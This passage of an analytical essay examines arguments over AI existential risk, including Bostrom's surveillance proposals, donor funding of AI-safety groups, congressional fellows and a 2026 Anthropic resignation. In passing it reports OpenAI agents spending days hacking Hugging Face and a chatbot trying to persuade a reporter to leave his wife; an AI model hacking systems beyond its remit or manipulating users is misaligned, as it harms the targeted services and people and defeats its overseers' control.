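Critics who fear drastic measures usually cite Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019 while he was running FHI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing how to put them back. So far most have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make in a kitchen, for example, a few murderous people could have destroyed cities at will. Other such technologies might let a state destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, cause a catastrophe in an experiment that nobody thought dangerous, or tempt millions of people into small acts that together cause ruin.

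Bostrom thought it unrealistic to stop developing new technologies, which left stronger policing and stronger global government. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that records them with cameras and microphones. Software watches for signs of danger, and "freedom officers" can send help, drones or the police. Cremer and Kemp quote his box of policy implications, which says that protection against certain "black balls", his term for civilization-destroying technologies, would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". They call this his preferred solution and warn that it would help aspiring autocrats. They also doubt that it would work, because there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States, and because the armies and large companies most likely to develop such a technology would also run the cameras.

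His defenders can reply that every step of the argument is conditional. Bostrom did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he warned that a system of this kind would itself create a risk of totalitarianism. Asking what would be needed if people could make nuclear weapons in their kitchens is not the same as recommending it for a world where they can't.

But the condition is weaker than it looks. In the same box, he wrote that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention. Nobody can see the colour of a ball before drawing it, so a government that took the point seriously would have to start building without evidence of a black ball. In a 2021 article for a wider audience, he gave hedged advice to readers with influence over policing or global governance, telling them to consider that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise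 our civilisation".

Bostrom had reasoned the same way about force in 2002. In *Existential risks* he imagined that a laboratory had invented machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, that destructive versions were easier to make than defences, and that some country refused to accept controls. He argued that if persuasion failed, other states would have to use force, and that the decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". The attack should go no further than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country. He also wanted to prepare public opinion beforehand, since waiting for a demonstration of the danger might be fatal. His case was hypothetical, but the invasion of Iraq a year later, one of Pinker's examples of a harmful false alarm, shows how badly a rule for pre-emptive attack can go wrong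 when the people applying it are mistaken about the facts.

### Limits on what the argument permits

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, because there are moral aims besides preventing disaster. Many longtermists go further and accept side-constraints, which are rules against acts such as killing innocent people, however much good might follow. Ord's book lists things not to do, including exaggerating the risks, taking irreversible action alone and being fanatical.

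Side-constraints answer Torres's buttons for anyone who keeps to them. They do less to settle disputes about surveillance, which violates privacy but does not kill. They may also be set aside when the stakes are high, since most people who believe in such rules think that a sufficiently terrible outcome can override them. Bostrom, in his paper on nanotechnology, accepted that there is a moral rule against attacking a sovereign state but argued that the need to save humankind overrode it. The important question is therefore how sure somebody has to be before breaking the rule, which the large numbers do not help to answer.

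A different defence rests on people alive today rather than the far future. Even the sceptical superforecasters' median of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies about 80 million deaths in expectation among a population of eight billion. Cutting that chance by a tenth would save eight million lives in expectation. That is easily enough to justify research, better vaccines and rules for dangerous laboratories, but it does not come close to justifying a recording device on every person alive, because that burden would fall on all eight billion. Resting the case on living people therefore reduces both the stakes and the measures they can justify, which is a considerable advantage.

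Others appeal to keeping options open. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *The case for reducing existential risks* that we have a chance to solve our other problems while civilisation lasts, and none if we go extinct. People who disagree about everything else can accept this as a reason to avoid extinction. It is less helpful for the wider idea of existential risk, as Cremer and Kemp point out, because some options exclude others. Slowing technology closes off the best available future in a transhumanist's view, but keeps a decent one within reach in someone else's. A permanent system of global surveillance would also close off many options, so the same argument that supports preventing disaster counts against the Vulnerable World remedy.

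### Whether any institute recommended drastic measures

Bostrom wrote his papers as an individual scholar, and the 2002 paper is older than FHI. FHI never campaigned for worldwide surveillance, and no government is known to have built such a system on his advice. The field's proposals that reached officials were mild. Cremer and Kemp give the example of "Future Proof", a report for British policymakers by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank close to the field. They complain that it favoured research into safe advanced AI over delaying or stopping the technology.

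The Future of Life Institute went further in its 2023 letter, asking for a pause of at least six months and calling on governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. The proposal was not extreme by the standard of the Patriot Act, since it named a time limit and concerned a handful of companies, but many people in the industry thought it was.

MIRI is the clearest exception. It calls for a halt with no fixed end. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, its founder, Yudkowsky, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This drastic proposal closely resembles Bostrom's hypothetical attack on the nanotechnology state, but Yudkowsky meant it for the present.

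Yudkowsky's argument, however, does not involve astronomical numbers of future people. He expects that everyone now alive will die if companies build a superhuman AI by present methods, and if he is right, eight billion deaths are reason enough for his proposal. Rejecting longtermism would therefore not refute it. The proposal rests on his near-certainty that the AI would kill us, and his opponents have to dispute that premise. His estimate is far above those of the AI researchers and forecasters in the surveys.

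## Whether donors' money manufactures concern

Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear advanced AI when almost no one funded such concern, but David Sacks believes that rich donors have paid for most of the fear since. In a November 2025 post on X, Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists and the groups they support, and called their donations "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's evidence to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped the organisations that warn about AI for years.

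Weiss-Blatt's maps list hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits, university labs and blogs. She argues that much of their money comes from a handful of people: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. By late 2025 she estimated that they had together spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy by far the largest giver. She calls this an "inflated ecosystem" that donors built from the top down, with no popular movement behind it.

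Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it also carried unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum." That is true but doesn't answer Sacks, who was asking how so many leaders came to share the view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gave a better answer. He told Roytburg that the groups on the map use similar language without necessarily coordinating, and that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. He said most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

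Fragmentation only partly answers the charge, since groups that never speak to one another can still owe their existence to the same three or four donors. But a map of grants can't prove the charge, because it shows only who funded whom, and the recipients might have held the same beliefs without the money.

### What the totals contain

Weiss-Blatt's total has grown quickly. In December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023*, it was half a billion dollars since 2014. A later count reached $883 million. She explained on X that both figures left out $665 million given to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which would raise them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 she published a new total of $2.879 billion, with five sources.

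| Source of money | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 2.034 | 71% |
| Future of Life Institute and its network | 0.486 | 17% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn's money) | 0.216 | 8% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss grantmaker | 0.112 | 4% |
| Schmidt Sciences, which funds mainly academic research | 0.030 | 1% |

Coefficient Giving's line is so large that the total depends on how she counted it, but published figures allow a rough check. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic study of these donors by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. Together, these figures come to about $850 million by the end of 2025,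 leaving nearly $1.2 billion of the $2.034 billion unexplained.

Some of the gap may be policy grants, since the figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only technical safety, security and field-building. Most of it must be money from 2026. Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion this year, including $352 million in August alone. A total published in October that counts the whole billion includes money not yet promised to anyone. Even the promised money will take years to spend. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, and the research group Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two.

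The FLI line differs because most of it appears to come from Buterin's joke-currency gift, which the institute has partly moved into sister organisations and partly kept as an endowment. Transfers between related charities do not in themselves persuade anyone. The size of the gift is also uncertain, because it depended on what the coins sold for. One article on Weiss-Blatt's own list of publications puts it at $665 million, while FLI reportedly realised about $500 million.

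The unexplained part of Coefficient Giving's line and the whole FLI line together come to about $1.7 billion, or 58% of the $2.9 billion total. Some of that money has certainly been spent by now, so 58% is an upper limit on the unspent share. Still, the total is far larger than the amount spent on frightening advertisements.

The breakdown by donor doesn't show what the money was for. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead research on making AI systems do what people intend. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together with the grants to Redwood and Epoch, these come to more than $300 million for technical research and data. Smaller grants on Open Philanthropy's old list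 went to computer scientists at Berkeley and the University of Illinois.

Research can alarm people too. Redwood's chief scientist helped carry out an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation is a poor example of manufactured concern because the agents did the hacking, though Sacks could fairly point out that donors had paid Redwood.

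Other totals are much looser than Weiss-Blatt's. According to the New York Post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, found that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The report also attributed more than $611 million of political donations to the network, and nearly all the money that went to candidates went to Democrats. It is hard to see how the total could reach $5.9 billion without including global health grants, such as those for malaria nets. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had donated a little over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, and that global health had received the largest share.

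*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year in funding, far more than the totals published so far, that depends on two AI companies listing their shares. If the money arrives, the question of how it affects a young field will be harder to avoid.

### Who persuaded whom

The arguments behind the worry are older than any of the donors' fortunes, which suggests that donors did not invent it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, was not being paid to raise the concern when he wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

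Most of the individual donors also seem to have been concerned before they gave. Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays online after his Skype years, arranged to meet him, and only then began to give. By the time he shared the taxi with Huw Price in 2011, he was already convinced and looking for an academic partner. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014 and gave FLI its $10 million the following January. James Martin differs slightly in that he seems to have persuaded himself before he paid Oxford to study the question.

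Holden Karnofsky's case is the best evidence, because he began as a sceptic who could withhold money. In 2012, while running GiveWell, he published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute explaining why he would not recommend donating to it. Four years later he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy began its large programme of grants on the subject. Tuna and Moskovitz came to AI in the same way. Forbes India traces their interest to effective altruism, and their early gifts included $1 million to FLI about a decade ago.

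People outside the donors' circle also share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 so he could speak about the danger. In 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany put up 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started to build safer AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Hinton is clearly outside the donors' circle, but several of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list helped pay for LawZero's launch.

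The donors may have decided how far the concern spread and in what form, though they did not invent it. They could have done this even if everyone involved was sincere, by choosing which researchers to fund. Researchers with other worries were looking for patrons in the same years, and the ones who succeeded had a story that appealed to men who had made their money in software: that a computer program would be the most important thing ever to happen.

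### Choosing who joins the field

Donors can shape expert opinion most simply by influencing who becomes an expert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young computer scientists think AI could end humanity, and a donor pays for 50 posts to study the danger. Most of the applicants will come from those 100. A journalist who calls the 50 AI safety specialists will then find that nearly all of them are worried, even though nobody has changed their mind.

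Campos and Schiff's account is partly an insider's, since Siméon Campos founded an AI safety nonprofit. In their telling, when donors began funding AI safety, the field had no university programmes or established credentials, so they had to back people without the usual signs of competence. The donors paid for online courses, some of whose students lacked the normal background, for forums where researchers share work without formal peer review, and for training schemes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Campos and Schiff think it "difficult to overstate the importance" of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the foundation express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. They contrast AI safety, which grew as an elite project, with the climate and animal welfare movements, which early on presented their causes as social problems and sought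 mass support.

They also repeat Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and partly blame the habits of the online rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at four places where the community produces and spreads its ideas (web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions) and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge had come to reinforce each other. For example, someone who joins through a careers adviser reads the forum, enters the competition, and then produces research that later recruits read.

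Neither study shows that the resulting beliefs are false. Volcanologists also consider volcanoes more important than most people do, and governments pay many of them. But eruptions eventually expose a volcanologist who is always wrong. Claims about extinction can't be checked this way, so a funder, as Campos and Schiff point out, has to judge success by indirect signs, and people choose those signs according to what they already believe. Such a field needs more independent judges than usual, but this one has few.

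Coefficient Giving has sped up its work so much that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's grant went through twelve days after the first conversation. The foundation also sees it as part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. A funder with good judgment can do a lot of good this way, and the staff have sensible reasons to hurry if they are right about the pace of AI. But very few people now decide what several hundred researchers will work on.

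The donors have not imposed a single opinion on the groups they fund. Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI, which now wants AI development to stop, and $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build the kind of AI MIRI fears. Some people in the field still think the OpenAI grant was a mistake because it helped to speed up AI. Others answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's safety work.

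### Staff in Congress

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, listed the offices where fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then leading the Senate's inquiry into AI, relied on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced a plan to license AI systems, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

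This is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations. The Washington Examiner reported these sums in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

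Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation, which supports that claim. But two of Horizon's profiles of fellows mention work on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. The fellow may have, but Republicans who worry about China have their own reasons to keep chips away from it.

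Critics disagree about the fellows as much as they do about the alarm itself. Politico's sources feared that talk of long-term danger would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the AI industry was putting its own staff in Congress. Sacks thinks the same network wants to stifle the industry. All of them are reacting to the fact that a fellow's salary comes from someone with an interest in the subject.

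Lazzaro compared the fellows with the industry's own spending. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. This comparison makes the donors look a little less influential than they are, because the companies were lobbying on tax, competition and much else besides AI, and a clever person inside a senator's office may have more influence than many lobbyists outside it.

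Any influence the fellows had did not obviously last. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems had him "freaked out". A year later he was co-chairing the House's AI task force, and said that he would need to know what the threat was before he could legislate against it. If money manufactures opinion in Washington, the same charge applies to the industry, which had by then sent many more lobbyists there. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that in 2025 the industry added political funds of $100 million, including a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sacks has since started a fund of his own, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

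### Journalists and influencers

Transformer is itself a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists its backers, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. Tarbell fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News.

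The arrangement became a public quarrel in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. FLI was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not dispute the reporting but complained to NBC that one of the groups mentioned had helped to pay the reporter. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said the centre never directs coverage and host newsrooms have total autonomy. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions.

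OpenAI had a point about the disclosure, which should have been there from the start. Its objection to the story was weaker, because the article was accurate and dealt with lawyers' letters, not extinction. Tani found that fellows had written pieces favourable to AI and pieces critical of both OpenAI and its more safety-minded rival Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

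Donors' money more plausibly affects which subjects get covered. Even if no one gives instructions, an editor with a small budget who is offered a free reporter on AI will publish more about AI, and a reporter who applied to Tarbell is more likely than most to think AI's risks deserve attention. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile account, calculates that the centre's grants average more than $7,600 an article. That is a lot for an opinion column but not much for an investigation that takes months.

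AI companies pay newsrooms too. OpenAI and Microsoft put up $10 million in cash and credits in 2024, partly to fund two-year AI fellows at local papers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a further round and discloses that OpenAI has also helped pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. The parallel is imperfect, because the fellows work on keeping the papers in business and do not cover AI, but a newspaper that depends on OpenAI for part of its budget still has a reason to go easy on the company.

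Donors have also paid for outright persuasion, and here the charge is better supported. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, has a leading part in the documentary she is reviewing. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, found that FLI, the British group ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation worked with influencers to spread warnings that superintelligent AI could subjugate or destroy humanity.

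Two small campaign groups, AIGSI × AISGF, are unusually frank about their methods. On their website, they ask for money to spread the message through targeted advertising and a chatbot that argues with visitors about the threat, a process they call "automated x-risk-pilling". They report that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "completely changed my mind". The figure covers only people who clicked on an advertisement and then answered a question about how persuaded they were, so it is bound to overstate the chatbot's effect. Even so, the groups cannot reasonably object when critics say that their aim is to buy belief.

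The most frightened activists have hardly any money. Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI, a group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, as a loose band of volunteers with no funding from the donors on her map. The group says it is poor. One of its organisers had been a jeweller for twenty years, and another, Sam Kirchner, had delivered food. Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after the group expelled him for assaulting a member, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats he had allegedly made. He had no grant to protect and seems simply to have believed what he had heard, which should trouble the people who fund the message more than the amount they spend on it.

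### Critics who need the same donors

Money can also keep scholars quiet, and this effect is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the papers they decided not to write. In the best-known account, posted on the effective altruists' main forum in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer described trying to publish "Democratising Risk" with Luke Kemp. She called it the most draining paper they had ever written and said they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it. She said some readers of the drafts had tried to stop publication, largely because it might offend important funders. Senior scholars had also told them privately that criticising central figures could cost a researcher, or a whole institute, its grants.

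Cremer complained that a field in which people have these fears is not free, whether or not donors would ever do what people fear. She did not claim that any funder had threatened anybody, and said she didn't know whether the fears were justified.

Two of the funders replied beneath the post. Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation helped make the case for longtermism, had recently left Open Philanthropy to run FTX's charitable foundation. He wrote that he was sorry the authors had worried, and that such criticism would not count against them or their institutions in any decision he made. Karnofsky agreed and said he was glad they had published.

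There is no reason to doubt either man, but their reassurance covers only deliberate punishment, and unconscious bias is a more likely danger. A grantmaker choosing between two good applicants may prefer the one whose reasoning seems sounder, and reasoning tends to seem sounder when it supports what one already believes. The rejected applicant won't know this has happened, and the grantmaker may not either, so a young researcher on a two-year contract couldn't test a promise to avoid it.

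After FTX collapsed, Cremer (2023) widened the complaint in *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She wrote that effective altruist donors had funded university institutes, think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and journalism, including a section of Vox. Such institutions are usually kept separate to restrain favouritism, and she thought that promoting one set of ideas through all of them at once would eventually damage rigour and fairness. By then, people who didn't dare to voice their doubts openly had been writing to her privately.

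Vox still published her article, though, and "Democratising Risk" came out. Both of the paper's authors had worked at institutes the donors supported, and David Thorstad's former employer, the Global Priorities Institute, appears on Cremer's own list of bodies they funded. Several of the best arguments against the institutes therefore came from people whose salaries those donors had at least partly paid. This is more reassuring than critics might expect, but the reassurance is somewhat limited because anyone who was deterred from publishing criticism is missing from the record.

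### What the public came to believe

Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. He attributed the gap to the donors' propaganda.

Comparing China and the United States can't show that donors' money caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations. Chinese newspapers work under a government that promotes AI, so if official messaging has distorted either number, it could as easily be the 83%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which carried the same figures, also reported 80% for Indonesia, 77% for Thailand, 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Sacks did not suggest that a well-funded campaign had frightened the Dutch. The pattern looks much more like a difference between richer and poorer countries, or between places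 that expect to gain from new technology and places that fear losing what they have.

The trend weakens Sacks's argument more than the comparison does. The American figure in the same index had risen by four percentage points since 2022. Over those years the donors' spending climbed, FLI published its letter calling for a pause, and newspapers ran many articles about extinction. If the money was making Americans pessimistic about AI, their optimism should have fallen. It might have risen further without the money, but Sacks offered no evidence of that.

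The question also asked about benefits and drawbacks in general, so a respondent who fears losing a job or is tired of fake videos counts the same as one who expects extinction. Campos and Schiff date the change in public awareness to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They mention the data leaks, offensive answers and false information that followed, and a chatbot that tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. People who had seen those things had reason to be wary without any influence from billionaires.

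Three events in 2023 then turned the wariness into a debate about catastrophe: Hinton's resignation, the pause letter, and a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Donors were behind the last two. FLI organised the letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, gathered signatures for the statement. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement, and very few of them needed a grant from anyone. The money paid for someone to draft the sentence, collect the names and ring the newspapers. That organising is a real power, because a worry that hundreds of experts hold separately makes no news.

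The donors' money doesn't seem to have won over the public. Reletter, a newsletter directory, reproduces the opening of "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", a piece from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter. It reports a study of which AI harms would move people to act, and says that years of pushing stories of human extinction had "failed to resonate". Adelstein, who is on the opposite side of the debate, had told Roytburg much the same thing. If both are right, the donors have had far more success with researchers, officials and reporters than with the ordinary Americans whose opinions Sacks was trying to explain.

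## Whether the alarm serves AI companies and their investors

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pay for much of the work that warns about advanced AI, have also invested in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some critics conclude that the two donors spread fear because it makes their shares more valuable. Many more suspect the AI companies of frightening people for profit. After a young researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, people argued publicly about both suspicions.

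### How fear could turn into profit

Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, sets out the usual accusation. AI companies and their allies tell the public that the technology could kill everyone, and worried voters press politicians for rules. The leading companies help to write those rules because they have the most expertise, and they make experimenting with new models too expensive for start-ups. The leaders therefore never face serious competition, and their investors gain. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that established firms come to control the rules meant to restrain them. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), a hostile conservative commentary, adds that a company whose product was misused could defend itself legally by pointing out that it had followed government guardrails.

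All of this is possible, but it depends on whom the rules bind. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, which the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up escapes most of them. Smaller rivals face more danger if they release open models, which anyone can download and run. Nathan Lambert, who supports such models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects severe restrictions on them if somebody uses one to deliberately attack a company. Those restrictions would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed systems. They would hurt Lambert, but he doesn't think the September alarm was an attempt at regulatory capture.

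A simpler accusation is that the alarm attracts investors, whether or not it leads to new laws. On this view, a technology that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors like to own powerful things. An essay in Undark says that "doomsaying is great marketing" and that it makes businesses and governments afraid of being left behind. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI's boosters and doomers are harder to tell apart than one might expect, because both proclaim its awesome power.

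In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says he thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding public debate with possible future risks when they face the threat of regulation. He distinguishes this from the strategy of American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. The capture theory, by contrast, is that AI companies use warnings to bring regulation on. Companies would find it hard to use the same warnings for both purposes, so evidence for Kayser-Bril’s theory tends to be evidence against the capture theory.

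### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

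International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* gives more of Coxon's argument than most coverage did. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had grasped it but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but he feared a later system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

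Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views.

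Coxon disclosed very little that was new. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." In the partisan newsletter *Follow the Power*, which supports David Sacks's view of the affair, amuse fairly observes that Coxon had made a forecast and that the press treated it as a disclosure.

### Who arranged the attention

Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative think tank Capital Research, called Coxon's post the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) quotes his case at length. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the post appeared. Within 15 minutes of the post, three people had shared it with their own comments. Thayer asked Musk's chatbot Grok who they were and named them as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network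 and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. All three groups campaign for limits on AI. A grantmaker at Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving shared the post 27 minutes after it appeared. Thayer also found that another of Moskovitz's foundations had given Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022.

Elon Musk, who owns both X and the rival AI company xAI, wrote that the affair looked like a set-up. He later called it a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" that had been long in preparation. Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026) cites Forbes as finding that Musk offered no evidence. Coxon replied with a selfie and said that he and his beliefs were real. He added that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if Musk hadn't fired them.

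Coxon had prepared the publicity and was not entirely frank about it. He told CNN that he had written the thread with a friend and asked others to repost it so that it might go "a bit viral". He told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noted that the words "organisation" and "before" narrowed his denial.

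The technology publication Pirate Wires obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) compares this with his appearance on Fox News the same day. Asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing, Coxon replied, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at best misleading. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI, so it does have a link to the institutes. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has long opposed talk of extinction, and notes that Pirate Wires did not show that the warnings were made up.

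Lambert's reading fits these facts best. He calls the episode "an opportunistic media coordination" and suspects that Coxon told safety advocates about his plan beforehand and asked for their help, which is normal practice. He also thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so far.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audience for Coxon's post with those for two earlier resignation messages. Jan Leike's very similar message on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days. Most of the same donors and advocates were around both times, so their network can't explain why Coxon's post did so much better. Lichtenberg instead points to a change in public opinion. By September, most people opposed new data centres, and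 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them quickly was a good thing. He adds that once a claim begins to spread, people take its popularity as evidence for it, whether it is true or false.

Coxon's finances don't fit the commercial theory well. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. Someone who wanted to profit by talking up the company would have waited. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a stake in the industry, but he was calling for a ban on the work that gives those shares their value.

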